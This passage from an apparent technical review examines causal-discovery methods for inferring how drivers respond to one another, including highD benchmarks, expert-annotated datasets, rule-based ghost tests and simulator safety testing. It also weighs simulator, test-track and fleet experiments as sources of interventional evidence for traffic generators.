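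On 3,396 highD scenes, this collision test reached an F1 score of 0.649, about 0.2 higher than DYNOTEARS. A version that also scored outcomes by speed and time-to-collision reached only 0.514.

The improvement comes from assuming that drivers act to avoid collisions. That is usually reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish the two models at the traffic light. The program checks whether the follower had a reason to respond to the lead car, but not whether the follower acted on that reason. At the light, the follower would hit the lead car if the lead car braked and the follower didn't, so the program would draw an arrow between them even if the follower had braked for the light.

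*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) estimates what each driver wanted instead of assuming the same aim for everyone. The program simulates the actions a driver could have taken, then searches for weights on speed, following distance, lane keeping and collision avoidance that would explain the action the driver chose. With these weights, it plans the driver's best action twice, once in the recorded scene and once in a version where the other driver did not act. If the two plans differ enough, it adds a causal link from the other driver's action to this driver's action.

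On 115 highD scenes the method reached an F1 score of 0.768, which isn't comparable with the earlier scores because the researchers ignored the direction of the links. They reasoned that a tailgating driver can also affect the car in front, whereas the 2023 benchmark had counted a link from the follower to the lead car as an error. The older collision test still scored slightly higher on the new scenes. In one scene at a road junction, the program found a plausible link for a bad reason, since the driver it simulated left the road in both versions.

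Weights inferred from a single decision also can't separate what drivers want from what they have noticed. A driver who looks at a phone and fails to brake resembles one who cares little about following distance. In a test, a warning sound might make the first driver look up and brake, but it would do little to change the second driver's behavior.

### Graphs from experts, rules and recent algorithms

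People can explain many driving decisions that algorithms get wrong. For *CASCADE* (2026), by Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues at NVIDIA, trained annotators recorded what caused each relevant action in 2,066 driving clips. The work took about 1,500 hours, including review, and produced 3,749 causal links. About 28% of the clips contained a chain of at least two links, such as a car stopping for a van that had stopped for a sign.

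Annotators marked about 3% of the causes of the camera vehicle's actions as unknown, but about 27% of the causes of other road users' actions. A traffic simulator has to reproduce those other road users. Video from the camera vehicle often doesn't show what another driver could see. Schmalfuss and colleagues call the causal links expert attributions and stress that nobody has verified them by intervention. When two cars stop at a red light, an annotator watching the video has no better evidence than a log provides about which of the two models describes the follower.

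Rules can label far more traffic, but their labels can't show which causal model is right, because the answer is built into the rule. *CaFe* ran its ghost test on 531,099 Waymo scenes. At a red light, a ghost of the lead car reaches the stop line, so the test attributes the stop to the signal. A ghost of the follower hits the lead car first, so the test attributes that stop to the lead car. In this situation, the test will therefore always favor the model in which the follower watches the lead car, even if the follower is responding to the signal. *CaFe* leaves a slowdown unclassified when the test can't attribute it to a road user or signal, because no test establishes that it was the driver's own choice.

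Some recent studies use an algorithm to discover the graph but restrict its search with expert knowledge. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) did not allow any arrow to start from the lane change itself. It reports that the learned graph followed the intended logic, but this is weak confirmation because the graph had to obey that rule. The graph also has an arrow from the gap between two vehicles to their time-to-collision, which is calculated from the gap.

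*teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (2026) describes a system that applies the PC algorithm to dashcam data on weather, road type and traffic density. The system also resamples the data many times and records how often each causal arrow reappears, which helps to discard arrows that arise by chance. Resampling can't detect a hidden common cause, because that would produce the same wrong arrow in nearly every sample. The paper presents the analysis as exploratory, and it is useful for suggesting what to investigate.

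Causal discovery has a clearer use when the subject is driving software in a simulator. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) infer graphs that connect the surrounding traffic, the ego vehicle's actions and its safety violations. Their program then changes the vehicles with the largest estimated effects. On Baidu's Apollo software, it found an average of 98.4 distinct violations, compared with 42.4 for the best alternative. A tester can check an arrow in the graph by changing the corresponding vehicle and rerunning the simulation. However, these graphs describe Apollo's responses to traffic rather than those of human drivers.

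### Why traffic is difficult for discovery methods

Drivers' attention is the most important hidden variable. Even the in-car cameras that recorded glances for the Chalmers model can't show whether a driver has understood what they see.

Cars often influence each other, which creates a loop that Koopmann and colleagues' method does not allow. Treating each moment as a separate variable removes the loop but adds many possible arrows. With ten time steps a second and a memory of 2.5 seconds, two cars already have 50 possible arrows between them.

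The arrows also change as the traffic moves, so each may hold for only a few seconds. A three-second approach to a junction contains 30 time steps but often only one decision, which is too little to establish an arrow. Pooling thousands of approaches provides more decisions but mixes drivers who follow different rules. If half the followers at the traffic light watched the car ahead and half watched the light, the pooled log would be the same as before. A tester could not use it to work out the proportions, which are needed to predict how many followers will crash.

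Finally, drivers act on events they expect. A follower who sees a queue over the roof of the lead car may brake before the lead driver does. A method that relies on the order of events could then infer that the follower's braking caused the lead driver's, when the queue caused both. Adding the queue to the data would help, but the follower may also have expected it from having driven that road at that hour before.

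### Where interventional evidence could come from

An experiment avoids most of these problems because the researcher decides at random when the event happens. A driving-simulator test like the one proposed earlier for the parked van would distinguish between the two models at the traffic light if some participants saw the lead car brake on green and others did not. Nobody can be hurt in a simulated collision, so researchers can test emergencies, and they can also track participants' eye movements.

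The main drawback is the number of participants needed. After one unexpected stop, a participant will probably watch for the next, so the first is the most informative. Comparing five braking strengths, with 100 new participants for each, would take 500 people. Participants also know that a crash has no consequences, which may make them less careful.

Test tracks add real brakes, tyres and physical sensations. Researchers can replace the lead car with a soft dummy, but they still have to limit speeds to protect participants, and each run takes time to set up. Participants also have even more reason to expect something unusual. Track tests are better for measuring how hard people brake once they recognise a danger than how often they fail to notice one.

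Automated vehicles could collect evidence from people who are driving normally. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, April 2026) proposes controlled deployments designed to probe human responses. For example, a fleet could choose at random between two gentle ways of slowing for an amber light and record what the cars behind do. If about half of the followers respond in a given way, 1,000 encounters with each setting would measure the difference in how often they do so to within about 4 percentage points. A large fleet could collect these encounters quickly during ordinary driving.

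But the other drivers have not agreed to take part, and some would be at risk if the variation went beyond normal driving. A company could not justify braking hard at a green light to test whether the car behind hits it. In their simulation paper, Howard and Kunze rule out experiments on public roads as impractical for this reason. Gentle variation seems easier to defend, particularly with public oversight, but it produces evidence only about gentle events, so a researcher would still have to assume that the same mechanisms operate in an emergency.

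People may also treat automated vehicles differently from human drivers. Rahmani and colleagues describe how a driver may keep close behind an automated vehicle after following one that drove smoothly, but leave a large gap after seeing one stop abruptly. These habits will change as automated vehicles become more common, and no large dataset yet tracks them over time. An experiment's results may therefore be wrong a few years later, and results from automated vehicles may not apply to human lead drivers.

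The review concludes that most models learn from passive recordings but have to predict the effects of interventions, and that data augmentation, adversarial training and self-play don't guarantee correct predictions. This conclusion applies to all four views of how to build a generator. Cornelisse, who led the self-play study described earlier, co-wrote the review.

Besides new data, the review calls for hybrid models that combine learning from data with a causal structure based on what people know about drivers' responses. At the traffic light, designers could specify that following drivers respond to brake lights, signals or both, and an experiment could measure how often each happens. This would need far less interventional data than learning every response from scratch. The Chalmers models of rear-end crashes already have such a structure, although their numbers come mostly from observation.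 The review does not test a hybrid model. An experiment on brake lights also would not reveal a third cause the designers had left out.

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, September 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, distinguishes two abilities that developers may confuse. Action-conditioned prediction means that a model takes a planned action and generates what may follow. Causal identification means that the data and stated assumptions are enough to determine how the world would respond to an action nobody took. A model can have the first ability without the second. For example, both followers at the traffic light predict what happens after the lead car brakes on green, but we can't tell from the log which prediction is correct.

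Ma and colleagues list four sources of evidence that could support a causal claim: interactive simulation, controlled experiments, natural experiments and learned models of how people respond. In a natural experiment, something outside the drivers' control changes the traffic, such as when a city alters the signal timing at only some junctions. Interactive simulation is the weakest of the four if the simulated drivers learned from driving logs, because it relies on the responses that are in doubt. Learned response models have the same weakness unless their training data include events imposed on drivers.

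The paper also recommends making assumptions and uncertainty explicit, and letting a vehicle wait or gather more information if the evidence is insufficient. A tester could apply the same principle by running a scenario under every causal model that fits the data. Suppose the ego vehicle is the lead car and brakes at a green light for a pedestrian. If neither kind of follower hits it, perhaps because it brakes earlier and more gently, the tester doesn't need to know which model is right. If only the car-watching follower stops in time, the tester needs an experiment with real drivers to find out.
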